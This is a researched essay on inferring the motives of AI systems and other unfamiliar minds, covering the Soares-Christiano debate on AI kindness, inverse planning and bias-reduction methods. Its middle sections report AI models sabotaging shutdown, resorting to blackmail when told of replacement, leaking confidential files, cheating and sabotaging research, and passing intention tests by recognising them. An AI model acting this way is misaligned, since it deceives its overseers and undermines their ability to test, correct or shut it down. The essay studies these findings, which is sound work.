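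Experiments can help here, because developers can repeat an AI's training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with human evolution. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Training on the same kind of code had almost no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

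Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result. As a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more willing to sabotage research and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

These results support parts of both arguments. Training left a lot undetermined, since nobody rewarded the models for hostility or sabotage. But the unintended behaviour resembled that of a person who would secretly write bad code or cheat, rather than a random selection from everything a mind could do. It mostly went away when the same act had an innocent explanation. A natural interpretation is that the models had learned from human writing which traits go together.

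Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the influence of that writing more directly in a January 2026 study. They trained fairly small language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed AIs behaving well or badly. Adding text about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misaligned choices in their tests from 45% to 9%, and adding text about badly behaved ones increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

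All these studies measured what models said or did in tests, so they are evidence about dispositions and only indirectly about motives. The last one also suggests that a widely repeated estimate of AIs' motives could help make later AIs fit it, because what people write about those motives becomes part of the process that produces the next ones.

### Would it care even slightly about weaker beings?

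In 2023, Soares and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AIs on human feedback, argued online about whether a very powerful AI would care about humans at all. Christiano asked about an agent just kind enough to use a trillionth of its resources to help whatever weaker beings exist get what they want. That much kindness would not stop it from harming them for a substantial gain, but it might stop it from killing them for a negligible one.

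Soares had argued in an earlier essay that human kindness depends on many accidents. Our ancestors gained allies by partly adopting each other's wishes, but a mind could also gain allies by being reliably honest or by making its thoughts easy to inspect. Even minds that did adopt each other's wishes would differ over how long to be patient, whom to include and what to count as cheating. Human empathy may also depend on a shortcut in which the brain imagines other people with the same machinery it uses for itself, so the thought of their pain can easily hurt us. An AI might represent people quite differently from how it represents itself, and understand their pain without feeling anything comparable.

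He also thinks reflection might lead an AI to abandon kindness. Suppose an AI is kind to people it can see but not to people far away, and notices the inconsistency. It could extend its kindness to everyone, or decide that the kindness was a mistake and remove it. Small differences in how it resolves such conflicts could greatly change how it behaves.

Christiano starts from the one intelligent species we know. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker beings want, so it would be surprising if AIs were almost certain to be a million times less kind. He accepts that a human trait is poor evidence if it led us to ask the question, as a liking for art might lead us to ask whether AIs like art. But human kindness didn't lead us to ask whether AI would kill us, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know that,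 kind or not.

He also argues that selection hardly acts against a trace of kindness, because it uses almost no resources. An agent with many unrelated preferences is also more likely to have a kind one. AIs might also become kind because developers train them to imitate people who are often kind and reward them for seeming kind.

Nobody in this exchange derived the following estimates from data. The best-known are from Christiano's summary of Yudkowsky's position, which gives evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs trained by current methods a chance near zero. Christiano said the argument from accidents could bring the probability for AI down to about 50% or somewhat lower, but that near zero "seems like a joke". He separately put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares guessed that people would end up dead, but he had not tried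 to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

### Ten accidents or ten chances

Christiano said that Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history and psychology that made us kind. They included our need to trade favours, our use of empathy to understand each other, and religion. Yudkowsky took the length of the list as evidence that kindness is rare, while Christiano thought it showed that there are many ways to become kind.

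The list can support either conclusion, depending on how the features combine. Suppose there are ten features, each with an independent 50% chance of appearing in another species.

| What kindness requires | Probability of kindness |
|---|---|
| All ten features | 0.1% |
| At least five of them | 62% |
| Any one of them | 99.9% |

Christiano argued that the features seem to add up, each making us somewhat kinder, so a species could lack several and still be slightly kind. He also correctly pointed out that a sum of many independent influences varies less between species than a single influence does. But neither side has measured how the features combine, and the 50% here is invented. If each feature had only a 1% chance, even the most generous rule for combining them would give less than 10%. One reader said the exchange had raised his estimate for evolved aliens above 5%, though he still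 expected AIs not to be kind.

The argument from messy preferences has a similar structure. If a mind has *n* independent preferences, each with probability *q* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Number of preferences | Chance of at least one if *q* is 1% | If *q* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

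A large number of preferences therefore makes a trace of kindness likely only if *q* isn't too small and the preferences are fairly independent. If they all came from the same narrow source, a thousand might make kindness hardly more likely than one would. The formula also applies to cruelty. Another participant asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of enjoyment in the suffering of its enemies. Christiano answered that he was discussing only whether AIs would be indifferent. Elsewhere he said that training gives AIs much less reason to be spiteful than evolution gave humans. That seems right for many kinds of training, but it is a separate argument from the one about messy preferences.

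### The right kind of kindness

Soares's main reply was that *q* is tiny if we count only the kinds of kindness that would leave us well off. An AI might grant wishes so literally that most people ruined their lives. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences might have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

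Christiano thought this made helping others sound much harder than it is. Most people would try something else if they found that the people they were helping hated it. Avoiding murder doesn't require a complete theory of what someone would want after ideal reflection. A third participant similarly argued that almost any attempt to learn what humans want would reveal that we don't want to die.

These replies make a better case that people would survive than that they would live well, and Soares partly accepted them. He said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and alter them to suit its preferences, and he suggested the argument could support a probability of at least one in a thousand. Christiano had asked only for a trace of kindness, so a zoo or a heavily managed reserve might satisfy his definition, though it isn't what most people would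 hope for.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive reflection. He expected he might himself end up seeing no reason to favour existing creatures over better ones that could replace them. Christiano replied that this was a claim about what humans would want after long thought, and he didn't believe most people would abandon nearly all their kindness. Human evidence can't settle the disagreement, because we can't observe the end of such reflection in humans either.

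The claim that selection against slight kindness is weak also depends on when selection stops. Christiano found one argument against the claim compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were much less capable than a superintelligent AI, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. If kindness often reduced an AI's reward, continued training would eventually remove it. He thought this applied only where kindness reduced reward. But the pressure might continue after training too, in the feral case that Boudry and Friederich feared. If AIs built their own successors and competed for resources, using even a small amount on kindness could be a disadvantage over enough generations.

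### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Some people argue that a superintelligent AI would leave us alone because the solar system is so large that it wouldn't need the Earth. In the 2024 essay that discussed o1, Yudkowsky calculated that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light to let the Earth keep its share. The same fraction of the 170 billion dollars then owned by the businessman Bernard Arnault is about 77 dollars, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault won't give you 77 dollars just because he is rich.

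He also rejected the idea that we could trade with the AI for sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that a less productive country can still gain by trading with a more productive one, but it assumes that both continue to exist. People didn't keep all their horses after cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth its hay. An AI might likewise produce more from our sunlight than we could offer in exchange.

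Yudkowsky concludes only that the Sun's size doesn't protect us unless the AI cares about us. If it did care, sparing us would take a very small share of the Sun's output. The next table compares that share with the share an AI would give up at different levels of kindness.

| Share spent on weaker beings | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| One millionth | The Earth's sunlight about 2,200 times over |
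| One billionth | The Earth's sunlight about twice over |
| One trillionth | About 1/450 of the Earth's sunlight |

Christiano's human figure of more than a millionth would therefore be ample. An AI that devoted only a trillionth to people could not leave the Earth as it is, but might still keep them alive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 billion watts for the whole population, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that. Growing food and keeping people warm would take much more than 800 billion watts, but a trillionth of the Sun's output would still be enough. This fits Christiano's remark that humans might have to die at a trillionth but not at a billionth.

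Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that an indifferent AI would have no reason to leave us sunlight, but they disagree about how likely indifference is. The essay therefore doesn't refute Christiano, though people often set the two against each other. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, any particular cause would probably get nothing. Christiano could answer that humans aren't a random cause to an AI that was developed among them and learned from their writing.

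### What each premise rests on

Both arguments combine observations with analogies and with defaults, meaning assumptions that someone uses until there is evidence against them.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans spend something on weaker beings (Christiano) | Evidence from one species, though the figure of a millionth is an estimate |
| Other minds are therefore likely to do so (Christiano) | Analogy |
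| Messy preferences probably include a kind one (Christiano) | Default about how preferences vary |
| Selection hardly removes cheap kindness (Christiano) | Default based on its low cost |
| Human kindness came from a particular history and kind of brain (Soares, Yudkowsky) | Some evidence, but much of the detail is conjecture |
| Other histories would seldom produce it (Soares, Yudkowsky) | Default |
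| An AI built differently would probably lack empathy (Soares) | Analogy, based on a difference from humans |
| Few kinds of caring would be good for us (Soares) | Default about the range of possible motives |
| A rich agent won't pay for what it doesn't want (Yudkowsky) | Follows from what wanting means; Arnault is an illustration |

The probabilities differ so much mainly because of the defaults. The training experiments are relevant to some of those defaults because they suggest that a model's traits come in recognisably human groups, which makes it harder to treat kindness as one arbitrary preference among trillions. But human writing also contains cruelty and indifference, and someone who gives money to protect forests may still eat meat every day. One participant observed that humanity spends far more on using animals against their wishes than on protecting them.

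### Who is reasoning from a wish?

Each side has accused the other of slanted reasoning. Yudkowsky calls many of the arguments that AIs will spare us "hopium", and complains that when he refutes one, people switch to another without admitting that the first has failed. That fairly describes motivated reasoning if they later return to the first argument. But someone can also have several independent reasons for hope, and refuting one doesn't refute the rest.

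Christiano accused Soares and Yudkowsky of claiming far more confidence than their arguments could support, and said that some of their evolutionary explanations of kindness were ungrounded. He also wanted people to stop arguing that death was nearly certain after a takeover, since this argument made them look unreasonable. Whether an estimate looks unreasonable is not evidence about whether it is true, but when another participant objected that Christiano's own figure was not alarming enough, Christiano said he was complaining about the stronger claim because it was wrong.

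Carlsmith, who mentions that he was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. We can use Bayes' theorem to check how much weight each deserves. Suppose a model behaves badly in a certain kind of situation 30% of the time if its motives are alien and 10% of the time if they are human-like. One bad result then favours alien motives by 3 to 1. A good result has probabilities of 70% and 90%, so it favours human-like motives by about 1.3 to 1. Under these assumptions, it is reasonable to give a bad result more weight than a good one, but five good results more than cancel it.

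The calculation changes if the alien candidate is a model that behaves well because it knows people are watching. Good behaviour is then about equally probable under either candidate, so someone who worries about this possibility can give that behaviour little weight without being inconsistent. But they have to say which observations would count against the worry.

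## Testing possible motives against behaviour

An estimator has to work out how an agent with a given motive would act before saying which observations would count against that motive. Inverse planning is a formal method for doing this. The observer starts from an agent's actions and asks which goal would make them sensible, reversing the usual process of choosing actions to serve a goal.

### Working back from actions to goals

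Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express the inference with Bayes' theorem:

P(goal given actions and surroundings) ∝ P(actions given goal and surroundings) × P(goal given surroundings)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the right-hand side is the familiar product of likelihood and prior. For the sender's message, we had to guess the likelihoods. Here a model of planning supplies them:

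P(action given goal) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

An action has a higher value the less effort the agent needs to reach its goal that way. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the highest value. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks that action.

Suppose an alien is heading for either A or B, which are equally probable at first. A wall is in the way, and the alien can go round it or through a gap. Going round is 1 unit cheaper than using the gap if it wants to reach A, and 3 units dearer if it wants to reach B. The alien goes round. (The numbers are invented, and the route counts as a single choice to keep the sum short.)

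| β | Likelihood if the goal is A | Likelihood if the goal is B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The same detour is stronger evidence of motive when the agent is careful than when it is erratic. If the wall had no gap, the alien would have to go round it whatever its motive, so the estimate would stay at 0.50.

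Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They told 16 participants that scientists had collected videos of an intelligent alien species, and showed them dots moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. Whenever a video paused, participants rated how likely each goal was. The most successful version of the model allowed an alien to change its goal on the way. That version's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

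That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a crude rule reached 0.96. The rule uses only the alien's last move and picks whichever goal it was moving towards. The rule and the planning model differed mainly when the latest moves fitted two goals equally well. If the alien had earlier gone round a wall with a gap in it, people remembered this and rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, as the planning model predicted. The crude rule gave A and B about equal ratings.

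In a second experiment, participants judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point on its path. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.95 with the model's predictions and 0.91 with the rule's. In a third, participants watched an alien make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. A version of the model that allowed for a stop on the way reached a correlation of 0.96, while an extended form of the rule reached only 0.54.

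These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, not success at finding out what an unfamiliar mind wants. The researchers also helped the participants considerably by telling them that the aliens were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, marking every possible goal with a letter. No single version of the model was best in all the experiments, because the third required different assumptions about what a goal can be. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the ratings fitted a lower β. Baker and colleagues suggest that these instructions may have led people to assume a more erratic agent, although the task was also harder.

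*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to social goals, such as whether one agent is trying to help another up a hill or stop it. This is closer to what people want to know about aliens, but to tell whether the first agent is helping, the observer still has to know what the second agent wants.

### Proposing new goals along the way

An observer often can't list every goal in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) presents a method that adds goals during inference. The method proposes goals that resemble the actions so far, then uses inverse planning to drop those that would make the actions irrational. It repeats both steps as more actions come in.

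The researchers tested it on a task in which the goals were English words. Suppose someone arranging letters has put down O, W, E and R. "Power", "tower" and "flower" all come to mind. If the person then reaches past a P and a T to pick up an L, only "flower" still makes sense. Guessing from appearances would keep all three words, while an exact calculation would have to consider every word the letters can spell.

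The method can still only test goals that its first stage suggests. This is a much larger problem for alien motives than for English words, because the suggestions have to come from someone's imagination or from a language model. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's explanations of a whistleblower's behaviour with a language model's. When the whistleblower had reported the matter, people named duty in 72 to 74% of their answers. The model named it in 35%, often giving concern for others instead. The model mentioned a competitive motive in only 0 to 1% of cases, but this rose to 55 to 93% when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge. A model asked to list an unfamiliar mind's motives might therefore omit hostile ones unless the question already hinted at them.

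### A bad move at chess

Even if the list includes every possible goal, it may be impossible to tell from behaviour which one is right. Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where her opponent can capture it without losing anything in return. She may want to win and have missed the threat, or she may want to lose because she is playing a child, and have chosen a good way to do it. Each explanation combines a goal with an account of how well she pursues it, and both make the move probable.

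Watching more of her games may not reveal her motives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can fail to identify an agent's goal even when they know what the agent would do in every possible situation. They call whatever turns a goal into behaviour a planner. For any goal and any behaviour, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the goal and produce that behaviour regardless.

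Most people would reply that we should prefer the simplest combination. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the planner together, and find that very odd combinations do well. Applied to the chess player, they look like this:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| None | Plays the moves she plays, whatever the goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Does what the goal rewards at once |
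| To avoid making the moves she makes | Does the opposite of what the goal rewards |
| To lose | Reverses the goal, then plans with her usual skill and blind spots |

The first three combinations are short because they contain little more than a description of her moves. A sensible account has to include her goal and each of her blind spots, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally. The last combination needs only one more instruction ("reverse the goal") than the sensible account, so it is about as simple. It also predicts the same moves in every game she could play.

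The result, like any measure of description length, depends on the language used to write the descriptions. We would already have to know which account is sensible to choose a language that makes it the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality, which behaviour alone can't establish. For the chess player, we might assume that extra time to think brings people closer to what they want. If she loses her queen less often in slow games, she probably wants to win, because under the reversed planner extra thought would take her further from her goal. We might also assume that her dismay at losing the queen is sincere, or that her errors are typical for players of her strength.

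The β in Baker and colleagues' model reflects another such assumption, that mistakes are random. The model's estimates are therefore wrong when mistakes are systematic. For example, if someone keeps missing the train because they always underestimate how long it takes to get to the station, the model would infer that they want to miss it.

Because people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions of this kind. For an unfamiliar mind, we would have to either apply those human assumptions, which is projection again, or find some other support for the assumptions we use.

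Looking inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, we could check whether her estimate came from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the labels on the program's parts were accurate.

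The theorem is a bigger problem for someone who wants to give the player what she wants than for someone who wants to predict her next move, because all the combinations in the table predict the same behaviour everywhere. Real observers have seen an agent in only a few situations, so they should worry about candidates whose predictions have agreed so far but will differ later. Observers can test these candidates in situations where the predictions differ, which they can't do with the reversed planner.

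### Which observations tell motives apart

An observation is diagnostic when its probability differs greatly between candidate motives. Suppose we think it 80% likely that a mind is well disposed towards us, and otherwise expect it to exploit us when it would benefit. In ordinary dealings, a well-disposed mind behaves well 99% of the time and an exploitative one 95% of the time, because exploiting us rarely benefits it. We then devise a test in which exploiting us would benefit the mind. A well-disposed mind passes 90% of the time and an exploitative one 30%.

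| Observation | Likelihood if well disposed | Likelihood if exploitative | Posterior (prior 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good behaviour | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary bad behaviour | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Passes the test | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Fails the test | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Good behaviour raises the probability that the mind is well disposed from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.99 / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95), or 0.81. A well-disposed mind is three times as likely to pass the test as one that is not, and it would take 27 independent instances of ordinary good behaviour to provide as much evidence. A long friendly record can therefore be weak evidence if friendliness was always the easiest course. Intelligence analysts look for diagnostic evidence in a similar way when they use the analysis of competing hypotheses.

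Baker and colleagues describe how to find such evidence in everyday life. A woman who sometimes makes a detour past a shop on her way home from work may just be wandering. If she also passes it on her way home from the doctor's and from a meeting across town, she probably means to go there. Seeing her set out from different places lets an observer distinguish a goal from a habit or an accident.

### When the agent knows it is being watched

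An exploitative agent that recognises a test can pass it by copying a well-disposed one. Suppose it recognises our test half the time, and passes 90% of the time when it does. Its overall chance of passing rises from 30% to 60%, and a pass raises our estimate that an agent is well-disposed from 0.80 to only 0.86. If it always recognises the test, a pass leaves the estimate at 0.80. Repeating the test adds little, since an agent that recognised it once will probably do so again.

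This problem affects tests of ability less. A student can't pass a mathematics exam just by knowing that it is an exam, but an agent may pass a test of its intentions that way. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws the same distinction between testing what models can do and testing whether they will misbehave.

Suspicion can also make a harmless agent look dangerous. A model that takes a strange scenario for a puzzle may break a rule because it thinks getting around the rule is the solution.

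### Do models that resist shutdown want to survive?

Both problems arose in an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A language model worked through mathematics problems until a message warned that asking for the next one would shut it down. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and some people took this as a sign that it wanted to survive.

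In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested another explanation, that the model may not have known whether its instructions to finish the problems took priority over instructions that would stop it from finishing. They ran each version of a similar experiment 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They defined compliance strictly, so a model that tried to save its work before requesting the next problem did not count as complying.

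| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. A model that valued survival for its own sake should still resist after finishing its task, and should resist more when it faces deletion. Instead, resistance stopped once the task was done or no longer came first, as it should if a model resists only in order to finish.

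The researchers acknowledge that the results don't exclude a weak wish to survive that gives way to clear instructions. A model that refused in 0.3% of runs would very probably have refused at least once in 1,000, so any remaining tendency in this setting must be rare. But Gemini may not have believed that it was in danger. Among the runs without the advance instruction where it didn't comply at once, a third included written reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the advance instruction, the share rose to 89%.

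Critics replied that the finding should not reassure anyone. The long-standing worry is that an AI will avoid shutdown as a means to whatever goal it has, and these models seem to have done that. A defender answered that a goal someone sets in words is much easier to control than one a model carries from task to task, because the same person can also say that shutdown comes first. The experiment can't settle the part of the disagreement that concerns future systems. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Several models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One of the people behind the original experiment later said that he and Nanda agreed that the cause was more a drive to complete the task than a wish to survive.

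The behaviour of models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Models working in a simulated company learned that a new system would replace them. In one version, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some distrusted the claim about the replacement, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from a wish to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests or from suspicion of the set-up.

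Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests and searched for harmful actions in new simulated situations. New situations matter because an old test is weaker evidence of a model's motives once developers have worked on it. The model could pass because its motives have changed or because it has learned how to behave in that kind of story.

### Recent investigations of model motives

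Some studies find a behaviour without separating its possible motives. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California experiments in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the human urge to protect others, may dislike harming any agent, or may feel something like solidarity with other AIs. The behaviour became more common when models knew that other models were present, but any of the three motives would lead to that. A test that put a human's project at risk instead of another model would be more informative, because solidarity with other AIs would give the models no reason to protect the project.

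*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes an example in which a model's goal is to avoid ten minutes offline. It can do this by sending its owner's confidential model files to an unauthorised outsider, and it chose to send them in 24 of 30 runs. The researchers also use a harmless action as a control, a kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues found missing in earlier work. But one version of the example labels the files as fictional and the action as part of a sandbox test, so the model may have chosen to send them without being willing to leak real files.

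For *Model Incrimination*, researchers built six environments in which models do something worrying. They first read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for ideas about its motive. Because that reasoning doesn't always reflect the real motive, they then changed the environment to see which idea predicted the model's behaviour. They concluded that one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, takes shortcuts because it is disposed to choose the option that takes less effort, but they couldn't establish whether it believed it was going against the user's wishes. Nobody knows the true motives in these cases, so the researchers rely on agreement between separate experiments.

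Asking the model is no substitute for such experiments. In one environment, Kimi read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers presented it as Kimi's own action, but never when it judged the same record as an outside observer.

Self-reports can provide some evidence about how a model behaves. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers made versions of GPT-4.1 more harmful by training them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them back. They also asked the models hypothetical questions, such as which moral direction they would steer a situation in if nobody were observing. The harm in the models' answers, their stated intentions and their ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.79 and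 0.90. The researchers leave open whether the models were reporting something about themselves or had learned to play a character that describes itself as harmful.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate apparent misalignment, observes that closer study has mostly turned up benign explanations. This is a reason to start with a fairly low prior for malice in a new case, but researchers have studied few cases closely, and most involved models that are no longer the most capable. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside investigators judged that the agents in that summer's Hugging Face incident were mainly concerned with how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

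To find out how well these methods work, researchers need cases where somebody knows the answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a hidden objective known to its makers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing such methods. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering deference, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and denies it when asked directly. An investigator's answer can be marked right or wrong, which is impossible for a motive that nobody planted. But a method that finds planted behaviours may still miss a motive that arose by accident in ordinary training, because such a motive could take a form that no researcher would have thought to plant.

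## Procedures that guard against bias, and how well they work

Someone estimating what a god or an alien wants has nobody to check the answer with, so wishful thinking could distort the estimate unnoticed. Several procedures are meant to prevent this, but researchers have tested them mostly on other kinds of judgement, such as who committed a crime or which rule produced a series of numbers. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well the procedures work when judging unfamiliar minds.

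### Considering the opposite

The simplest procedure is to ask how we would have judged the evidence if it had pointed the other way. Someone convinced by a sender's friendly greeting would ask whether an equally well-made threat would have convinced them that the sender was hostile. This guards mainly against holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested the procedure in two experiments. One examined how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Participants were either told to consider the opposite or given materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This fits Kunda's finding that people who reason towards a wish feel objective while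 they do it. They already think they are being fair, so they see nothing to change when asked to be fair.

Considering the opposite can also add candidates to a list. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants try to work out a rule that fits any three ascending numbers, but they are told only that 2-4-6 fits it. They propose other sets of three numbers, learn whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they think they know it. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and try 8-10-12. Every set that matches this guess also fits the real rule, so these tests can't show that the guess is wrong, and only about 20% of people find the rule at the first attempt. Someone who thinks a sender is friendly and looks only for friendly acts has the same problem if the sender's real motive would also produce friendly acts.

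Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, had one group list the properties of the sequence 2-4-6, while a second group also named the opposite of each property and built new tests from it. A third group got no prompt. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. Participants who did so repeated the same hypothesis less often and were more aware that the order of the numbers mattered, though they didn't run more tests.

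The procedure also helps when somebody has already suggested a number. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that a suggested value influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it. An estimator who has just read that 36% of Americans expect hostile aliens could do the same before choosing a prior.

The results are less encouraging when the evidence is more complicated. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers a case file based on a real wrongful conviction. The file made an innocent man look guilty, and then new evidence showed that he could hardly have reached the scene in time. Half the officers listed ways in which the new evidence supported their earlier analysis, and half listed ways in which it contradicted it. The researchers also varied whether officers began by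 naming a suspect or by reconstructing what might have happened. Neither variation affected how guilty the officers thought the man was, and the average rating was between 42 and 45 out of 100 in all four groups.

Officers who had looked for contradictions did propose more investigative steps that would test their assumptions. But that difference disappeared when the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions, so it's weak evidence that the instruction helped. Lenz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by O'Brien, in which telling people to refute their first hypothesis reduced bias but having them think of alternatives did not. If that also holds for motives, considering a hostile motive won't reduce bias much unless the estimator also looks for evidence against the friendly one.

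### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to make analysts compare several explanations at once. In outline, the analyst:

1. lists the possible hypotheses and the relevant evidence;
2. draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence;
3. works along each row, rating how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis;
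4. removes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart;
5. adds up the inconsistent ratings in each column, and treats the hypothesis with the lowest total as the most likely;
6. checks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items;
7. reports the conclusion and names future observations that would change it.

The first step guards against a short list, and working along the rows guards against collecting only the evidence that suits a favourite.

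The scoring rule is harder to defend, because it ignores how well the evidence supports a hypothesis. Suppose four observations fit motive A very well (a likelihood of 0.9 each) and a fifth fits it very badly (0.1), while the same four are neutral for motive B (0.5 each) and the fifth fits it rather badly (0.3). The method prefers B, but the evidence favours A by 3.5 to 1. The method also has no step for prior probabilities.

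Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use the method or to work in their own way. Their task, which is unusually close to the subject here, was to judge which of four invented tribes a captured stranger belonged to. Two tribes were friendly and two were hostile. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics were in each. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem makes the hostile Conda the most probable (46%), followed by the friendly Dengo (31%).

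| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

The training made analysts more thorough but did not improve their accuracy, probably in part because it drew their attention away from the priors. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the other hostile tribe, the Acanda, 5%, and the final probabilities imply that the evidence fitted both about equally well. An analyst who ignored population shares therefore had little reason to prefer the right answer to one that was one-sixth as probable.

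Most of the trained analysts didn't apply the method as designed. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, and only one used the rating scale consistently. The trial therefore shows the effect of half a day's training in the method, and someone who followed it exactly might do better or worse.

The same analysts also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. The average total was 177% with the method and 154% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Anyone who has assigned probabilities to a list of candidate motives can make the same adjustment in a minute.

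Other trials had mixed or negative results. In one with 24 people, the method reduced bias only among those with no experience of analysis. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either training in the method or general information about biases. The two groups rated a suspect's guilt about equally, but both had preferred questions that might clear him, so there was little bias to correct. The matrix probably still helps ensure that nobody skips a hypothesis or a piece of evidence. To weigh the evidence, an estimator would do better to put a likelihood in each cell and use Bayes' theorem.

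### Deciding before seeing the result

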